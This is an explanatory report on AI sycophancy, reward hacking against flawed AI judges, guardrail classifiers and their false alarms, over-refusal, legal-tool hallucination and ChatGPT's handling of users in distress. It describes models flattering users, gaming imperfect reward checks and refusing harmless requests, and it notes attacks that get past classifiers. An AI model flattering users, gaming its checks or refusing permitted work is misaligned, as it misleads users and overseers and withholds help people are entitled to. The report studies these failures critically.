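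Two other experiments, in which 1,605 people considered imagined conflicts, had similar results. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the advice came from a person significantly changed their judgments about the conflict. A label warning users they are talking to an AI would therefore probably not protect them from this effect.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) came to a more reassuring conclusion. The study asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, and how to interpret evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a more sycophantic one, and the rest did not use a chatbot.

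The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures, giving 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than those who decided alone. Talking to the chatbot also improved accuracy on questions that had a correct answer. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% had expected AI advice to push people apart.

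Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with advice that challenged the user, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no advice. A sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still worse than a frank one. The papers also covered different topics. A chatbot can contribute useful facts to an investment decision even while flattering the investor, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account.

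The papers' findings also differ on what users want. Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot to one that disagreed with them, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like validation only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. This is evidence against the fear that competition for users must make chatbots steadily more flattering, but it doesn't show that the present level is harmless.

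Some effects may not show up in ratings. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed people's views with a neutral one, and examined how people then felt about dealing with other people. A company would not learn about those feelings from a thumbs-up at the end of a chat.

### Better judges and better rewards

Expertise is not enough to make raters reliable if they have to rush. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment had relevant experience and earned more for correct verdicts, but in the reading task they still accepted most of the wrong answers the model gave after RLHF. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers for that task. Giving raters that much time for every answer would be far too expensive, so developers look for ways to use less human judgment or to use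 it where it matters most.

A program can check code and formal proofs, and how persuasive an answer sounds doesn't affect the result. DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason using mostly rewards based on such checks. But the check has to be complete. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward depended only on the two easiest tests for each problem, and the model did not become noticeably better at writing programs that passed all the tests.

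Another approach is to write principles for good answers and have an AI model judge answers by them. Anthropic introduced a version of this, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods because the bias they studied comes from what people prefer, not from errors in recording those preferences. Naveed and Fain's objective assistant is recent evidence that written instructions can make a difference, although it followed them during use, without extra training. The instructions raised its accuracy under pressure by 22 points, but users liked it less. A company that adopts such principles and then chooses between models by popularity may lose the improvement.

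Developers can also subtract points for agreement when they know the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the example of the 60% majority, the penalty is 0.41 points, which cancels the agreeable answer's lead, but the model still gives that answer half the time. The calculation is theoretical, although Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a program that reliably recognises agreement, and the chatbot might learn to endorse mistakes in ways the program misses.

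*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get more from a small number of expert judgments when developers use an AI judge because experts are too expensive to grade every answer. The AI judge's grades may match the experts' on typical answers but be too high on a rare kind of bad answer.

Suppose a model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 tries, and the judge wrongly scores it one point above a good one. If experts check 100 ordinary answers, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a bad one. But with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e^10, or about 22,000, and the trained model gives bad answers about 96% of the time.

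The proposed solution is to exploit the judge's weakness on purpose before the real training begins:

1. Developers train a trial copy of the model against the flawed judge, so that the copy produces the answers the judge overrates.
2. They draw a sample of the copy's answers, giving extra weight to its less common ones.
3. Experts grade the sample, and the developers use the grades to correct the judge.
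4. They train the real model against the corrected judge.

This procedure reduced reward hacking in experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, while having experts grade the original model's ordinary answers did not. The supporting theory assumes that the judge's scores were already fairly close to the experts', which developers usually cannot verify. The experts must also be able to recognise a bad answer.

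## How guardrails work and what they cost

Better training changes what a model tends to say, while guardrails limit what reaches the user when a bad tendency remains or there hasn't been time to retrain the model. Guardrails are often quick to add, but a company has to decide which answers to block, and it will also block some good ones.

### Refusals and partial answers

Some guardrails are part of the model itself. Developers train it to decline certain requests, often with little explanation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were the same one-line apology. Newer models more often give reasons.

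Having a model either answer or refuse works well when a request is plainly malicious, but badly when the same information has both good and bad uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, then refused a differently worded request for the same details. The model's response depended on what the user seemed to intend, even though the danger came from the details themselves.

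OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could. In this training, two scores between 0 and 1 determine the reward for an answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5, so training favours it.

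Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 kept to OpenAI's rules more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's purpose was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one trained to refuse. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the one trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the one trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. In the automated grading, however, the new version scored slightly lower on safety for malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

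When the new method failed, the unsafe answers were usually less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. All these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own method.

### Instructions and product limits

A company can change a model's standing instructions within hours, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025. But the model has to interpret the instructions, and they can have the opposite of the intended effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more harmless requests after researchers told them they were working in a criminal law setting. It cites a similar result in cybersecurity, where telling models that the user had authorisation made them refuse more often.

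Product limits restrict what people can do with a chatbot, so they can prevent a failure without anyone having to recognise a bad answer. Microsoft's cap of five questions per session stopped the long conversations in which Bing's chatbot became confused, but also long ones that were going well.

Other limits, such as ChatGPT's protections for teenagers, depend on who the user is, which companies often don't know. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports at least five cases of people getting around controls meant to block access to Claude from certain parts of the world. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real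 time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

### Rare messages and false alarms

Companies also run classifiers alongside the main model. A classifier can check the user's message, the chatbot's answer or both, and then block the answer, send the request elsewhere or alert a person. Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the content it screens for is rare.

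Suppose 1 message in 10,000 comes from someone in a crisis. A classifier catches 99% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million messages contain 100 from people in crisis, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms. In general:

share of alarms that are real = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all messages that are crisis messages), c is the share of crisis messages that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. In the example, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged messages are crisis messages.

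A classifier usually gives each message a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more people in crisis. With invented figures for the two higher thresholds, the results for a million messages might be:

| Threshold | Crisis messages caught | Crisis messages missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
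| Low | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the chatbot only adds a helpline number to its answer, 10,000 false alarms may be tolerable. If a person spends five minutes reading each flagged conversation, the low threshold creates about 840 hours of work for every million messages. If police visit the user after an alarm, even the high threshold may be too low, because most of those visits would be mistakes.

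A company can also run the flagged messages through a second, more careful classifier. About 1 in 100 of them is real, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all messages, so a second classifier with the same error rates as the first would be right more often when it flags a message. It would keep 98 of the 99 real cases and only about 100 of the false alarms, so roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice it would probably do worse, because the messages that the first classifier got wrong are likely to be hard for the second one too.

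### Layers that fail together

Companies often combine guardrails in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose that each of two classifiers misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the results depend on whether one alarm is enough to block a request:

| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
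|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two can block | 1% | 2% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

The 1% in the second row comes from multiplying 10% by 10%. That is correct only if the second classifier is no more likely than usual to miss a request that the first has missed. The general calculation is:

missed by both = missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

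If two classifiers each miss 10% of the requests they should block, and their errors are independent, the pair misses 1%. If the second instead misses 60% of the requests that got past the first, the pair misses 6%. If both miss exactly the same requests, the pair misses 10% and the second classifier adds no protection.

Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share errors. If those examples lack the slang that teenagers use for suicidal feelings, both classifiers will probably miss it. A company therefore needs to measure how often its layers fail on the same cases, which it cannot calculate from their separate error rates. Classifiers that use different kinds of evidence should share fewer errors.

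### Anthropic's classifiers in use

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on classifiers in a real product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the company's first system, which aims to stop people from using Claude to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. The researchers wrote rules for what to allow, such as explaining the properties of household chemicals, and what to block, such as explaining how to purify restricted ones. They used a language model to generate examples of both kinds, then trained classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks Claude's answer as it is written and can stop it partway through.

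In an automated test, Claude with the classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get forbidden information about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The attempts used methods designed to defeat trained refusals, so the 14% figure does not apply to ordinary harmful requests. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate in real use by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic noted that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

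*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interrupts far fewer people. A first check that needs little computation examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second check, so a false alarm at the first stage does not cause a refusal. In an early version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The final version's first stage is a probe, a small program that reads the main model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already produced that activity. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads the text. The researchers found that the two picked up different signs of harm and worked better together than either did alone.

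When Anthropic ran this system on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in a million. Many of these flags were probably still mistakes. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, at most 10 of the 500 flags would be correct. Determined attackers still get past many defences, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to them.

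Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because it judged that the model could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, including many it knew were harmless. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A less capable Claude model answered the blocked questions instead. Anthropic says the classifiers for all subjects combined triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

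Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users still complained because harmless requests set off the safeguards and some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Moving the threshold alone would have let more dangerous requests through, whereas a better classifier can flag fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on dangerous content, a less precise result than the 85% figure.

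Tightening a classifier can also increase false positives. When Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier in June to close a gap that Amazon researchers had found, the new version blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

Users can report a false alarm only if they know a guardrail has acted. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard against some uses in developing other AI models. Anthropic soon agreed to make it visible, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

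### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a program written in the Python language. A model that reacts to the words "kill" and "python" may refuse. Tests for over-refusal use many questions like this, which sound dangerous but are not.

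Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models whose weights are public. Other language models graded the answers. These are the results for four of the models on one set of questions:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
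| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two kinds of error were almost uncorrelated across all 21 models (−0.03). Raising a single classifier's threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while a better-trained model can make fewer of both, as Qwen did. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. The harmful-answer figures are less certain than the refusal figures because the two grading models often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

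Over-refusal also affects some people more than others, and a guardrail meant to protect a group can make a chatbot less useful to that group's members. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. A related model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

Most of these models are small and old by now. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models and found the classic over-refusal tests "close to saturated", so those tests no longer reveal much. But even when a model passes them, a separate classifier can still block too much, as biology students using Fable 5 discovered.

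### Gemini's image generator

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create images of people, but had to switch it off within three weeks. Gizmodo (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to depict white people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

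The failure came from Google's attempt to prevent a different one. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explains that Google tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent pictures. Because Gemini has users all over the world, Google also wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to produce people of various ethnicities. But the tuning did not account for requests where variety made no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. Separately, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

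A small test could have revealed both faults. Google had a general rule, and testers only needed to look for requests where it should not apply. A few dozen prompts about Vikings, medieval kings and German soldiers would probably have been enough. A company that tests a guardrail only on the failure it is meant to prevent will miss this sort of damage. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on.

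### Answers grounded in documents

Companies try to reduce hallucination with retrieval. The system searches a collection for documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. If a lawyer asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can read the date in a legal database instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Legal publishers made strong claims for this method. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three such products in spring 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford-led study. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions based on the results. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained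 a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents, so retrieval seems to have helped. But part of the improvement came from the products answering fewer questions. When the Westlaw product and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

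Errors came both from the search and from how the model used the results. A search may find a passage that resembles the question but comes from the wrong court or an overturned case. The model may then mistake one side's argument for the court's decision. One Westlaw answer stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided, and another stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

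The researchers included difficult questions and some with false premises, so lawyers may have seen different error rates in everyday work. LexisNexis also released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and the language models behind such tools have improved a great deal since 2024. The study shows that an answer can link to a real document and still be wrong, but not how often today's tools hallucinate.

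### Why plausible errors get through

Guardrails work best against content whose wording alone shows that it is harmful. A classifier can learn to tell instructions for making a nerve agent from a soup recipe, though it may make mistakes in borderline cases. A believable factual error has no such marker. "You have 30 days to appeal" and "You have 60 days to appeal" are equally polite and fluent, so a classifier that uses only the wording cannot separate them at any threshold. Catching the error requires checking the statement against the correct deadline.

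A program can catch some factual errors by looking up claims. Checking whether a cited case exists, for example, would have caught the invented cases that lawyers have submitted to courts. But that check would miss a false claim about a real case. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided.

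## ChatGPT and people in distress: a failure, its repairs and the tests of them

A true, polite answer can still harm the person who gets it. A chatbot can help someone who is changing jobs write a goodbye letter, but the same help could harm someone who said an hour earlier that they wanted to die. A guardrail that checks one message at a time cannot distinguish these cases. OpenAI has spent more than a year repairing this kind of failure in ChatGPT, and outsiders have tested the results.

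### What OpenAI admitted in August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the protections ChatGPT already had. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models to respond with sympathy instead of giving self-harm instructions. ChatGPT referred people who expressed suicidal intent to a crisis line, and classifiers blocked answers that broke the rules.

OpenAI admitted that these safeguards worked best in short exchanges. In long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. The classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were. OpenAI had concentrated on acute self-harm, so ChatGPT could miss other kinds of crisis. If someone who had not slept for two nights said they were invincible and could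 drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and encourage them.

OpenAI wrote that it had learned over time about the problem with long conversations. Testers might have found it without a public release, since they can hold long conversations themselves, and Microsoft had reported in February 2023 that long sessions confused Bing's chatbot. It would have been much harder for testers to reproduce what a person in real distress says over several weeks.

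### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published its admission on 26 August 2025, the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from his loved ones when he talked about his mental health, and that it became his suicide coach.

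OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. In OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company added that the complaint used selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

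The number of referrals cannot settle the dispute, because a chatbot can recommend help and later give a dangerous answer that it should have refused. OpenAI described this kind of breakdown in August. Even if ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer, that would not by itself prove that it caused the death.

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' case with 12 others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter law on defective products.

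### The October 2025 update

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published its measurements later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the models' responses.

OpenAI itself defined what counted as a failure. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in each kind of sensitive conversation, and outside experts reviewed them. Its estimates of failures in real use count every response that does not fully comply with the guides, so they can include clumsy answers as well as dangerous ones.

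| Subject | Fall in undesired responses, real use (estimate) | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings of hard cases | Hard cases passed in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

The columns disagree partly because they use different baselines. The estimates from real use and the automated tests compare the new model with the 15 August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. But this makes the clinicians' lower figures more surprising, because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the same was true of the clinicians' cases, 100 undesired responses from GPT-4o would have become 75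 or fewer in August and 61 in October, an improvement of at most 19% between the August and October versions.

A better explanation is that the clinicians rated responses to especially hard conversations. A model can improve a great deal on typical conversations while still doing poorly on the hardest ones.

The clinicians' disagreements may also have hidden some of the improvement. They reached the same verdict on a response only 71–77% of the time. Suppose that every response has a correct verdict and that each clinician independently gets 15% of verdicts wrong. Two clinicians would then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, which fits OpenAI's figures. If the true rate of bad responses fell from 50% to 10%, the clinicians would record 50% before the update, but afterwards they would record:

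0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%

An 80% improvement would look like a 56% one.

The automated tests probably err in the other direction. OpenAI built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes the next model look better by comparison. Suppose two equally good models each fail 1,000 of 10,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the first model's 1,000 failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%. Real models share many of their failures, so the effect would be smaller, but some of the rise from 27% to 92% could have come from the choice of cases.

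OpenAI also used its guides both to train the model and to grade it, so a high score may show only that the model learned the guides, which could themselves be wrong. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, and they show a smaller but still substantial improvement.

The update may have made the model slightly less reliable on factual questions. The new version's hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 52%, up from 49%.

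### Measuring something rare

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that these signs appeared in about 0.01% of all messages. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At ChatGPT's size then, that was about 1.2 million people. A third group, also 0.15% of weekly users, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot and overlapped with the first two.

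At those rates, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about one with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has to search for such messages with automated tools, and when the target is this rare, even an accurate tool produces many false alarms. The estimated 65% improvement covers only conversations that the tools recognised, so it leaves out people who hid their distress well enough to escape detection. OpenAI warned that small changes in method could noticeably alter its figures and that later measurements might not be comparable.

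Readers can also tell little about how much risk remains from the 65% fall in undesired responses in real use, because OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If 10% of responses had been undesired, 3.5% would remain so, and if 60% had been, 21% would.

### Carrying a warning from one chat to the next

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced more work on the weakness in long conversations. On tests in which the danger became clear only gradually, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to other people.

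If the 50% figure means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier version scored at most 67%, because the new score can't exceed 100%. Either ChatGPT had become less reliable since October or, more likely, the new tests were harder. The 95% figure evidently applied to one set of conversations, not to long conversations in general.

OpenAI also addressed a gap it had acknowledged in August 2025: someone might express suicidal intent in one chat and then open another. A separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. As a result, a request that looks harmless in a new chat may get a more careful answer.

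In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT treat someone as a danger because of something they never said. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

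The work covered self-harm and harm to others, but was not designed for delusions like those of Allan Brooks, who believed for three weeks that he had revolutionised mathematics.

### Outside tests in 2025

Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers in October 2025. It credited OpenAI with meaningful progress, including parental controls and better crisis detection. But it found that the safeguards still weakened in long conversations and that alerts to parents about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late.

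In November, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) gave four chatbots a worse rating, "Unacceptable", as sources of mental health support for teenagers. Researchers at Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions, using teen accounts where a company offered them. Claude's terms require users to be adults.

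The chatbots often handled a single explicit message well, and their responses about suicide and self-harm had improved significantly. They did much worse when symptoms emerged gradually over a conversation. They missed signs of psychosis, mania and eating disorders, or offered a medical explanation for a psychiatric emergency. These tests took place after OpenAI's October update, so they support its claim to have improved responses in the most explicit cases, but they do not show that it solved the general problem. The testers did not study whether teenagers acted on the advice or what happened to them afterwards.

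### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of instructions, classifiers and product settings that it switches on for accounts it thinks belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had been testing ChatGPT on teen accounts since July, so it could repeat the tests after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), gives the results from more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after.

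The mental health tests used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a referral to outside help. The testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
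| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Urgent language, such as advice to act immediately | 88% | 78% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary, but it had missed nearly as many before. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be due to chance. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be due to chance.

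The changes also varied by condition. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 64% to 32% for psychosis. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share that offered some resource stayed at 88%. For substance use, hotline referrals rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), none of which needed one. Teenagers who see too many unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

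Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's responses to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards only 13% did. OpenAI's critics had objected in 2025 that follow-up questions kept teenagers talking to the chatbot. Asking fewer questions reduced that problem, but it may have made ChatGPT less likely to check whether a teenager was in danger. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT still invited teenagers to continue the conversation in other ways.

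Other protections worked. ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual role-play that testers requested, before and after the launch. It generally avoided helping with self-harm or disordered eating, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound and some of it better than before. It was less consistent about violent role-play, which it sometimes continued just after stating a limit.

One fault was that ChatGPT sought feedback during a simulated conversation about worsening psychosis. It asked the tester to choose between two responses to help evaluate a new version. A company that counted such choices as ordinary preferences would learn what appeals to someone who may be unable to judge what is real.

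### How much the comparison can show

Common Sense Media ran its two sets of tests one after the other, so it cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT for Teens from the effect of any change OpenAI made to the underlying model between July and September. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped. If hotline referrals had also fallen on those accounts, the teen settings would be a less likely cause.

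At least three experts rated the quality of the responses to each prompt, but Common Sense Media did not calculate how often they agreed. OpenAI's clinicians had disagreed on roughly a quarter of responses. Checking whether an answer names a hotline takes less judgment than rating its quality, so the referral figures are probably more dependable than the quality ratings. The testers all used accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area and were following scripts rather than going through a real crisis.

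The results for parental alerts are harder to interpret. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch each came within an hour of the disclosure.

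Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated its help page to say so. An account with weeks of history has usually also been linked for weeks, so this delay could produce the same pattern. But Common Sense Media stood by its conclusion after finding that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The delay cannot explain the missing alerts on those accounts. Even where it does explain them, a parent who linked an account because of an urgent worry would not have known that alerts would not work for about the first three hours.

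Some teenagers may never get the new protections. For seven days, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds while talking about middle school and giving their age as 13. ChatGPT's answers mentioned this age, but OpenAI's system never switched the accounts to the teen version. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged its automated systems could make mistakes.

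### How OpenAI's gains fit with the outside failures

The improvements OpenAI reported and the failures Common Sense Media found can both be real. A chatbot whose failure rate fell from 74% to 26% would have improved by 65% but would still fail in more than one case in four. OpenAI mostly reported how much its models had improved, while Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT met a fixed standard. For the most serious dangers, that standard was a referral in at least 95% of the cases that needed one. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

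The two organisations also disagree about what a good response contains. Common Sense Media's count of resources left out advice to talk to a trusted adult. If it had counted that advice as a referral, ChatGPT would have scored at least 87% before the launch and at least 94% after it. The published figures do not show whether that combined score rose or fell. A parent may be the best person for an unhappy teenager to approach, but not if the parent is the problem. OpenAI and its critics could settle part of their dispute by agreeing beforehand when advice to talk to a trusted adult is enough and when a response must also name a hotline or a doctor.

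A difference in definitions cannot explain everything, because ChatGPT also used less urgent language and almost stopped asking safety questions, which are changes in its behaviour by any standard. They suggest that a company can improve the answers it measures while losing something useful that it doesn't measure. OpenAI's October 2025 figures also describe a model it has since replaced, so they cannot show that later versions kept the improvement.

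In a fairer test, outside clinicians would write new conversations, keep them secret from OpenAI, and run them on each version of ChatGPT before its release. The clinicians would judge the responses without knowing which version produced them, and OpenAI would publish the actual failure rates for each condition. Common Sense Media has asked for access to ChatGPT before and after release, and that access would make such a test possible.

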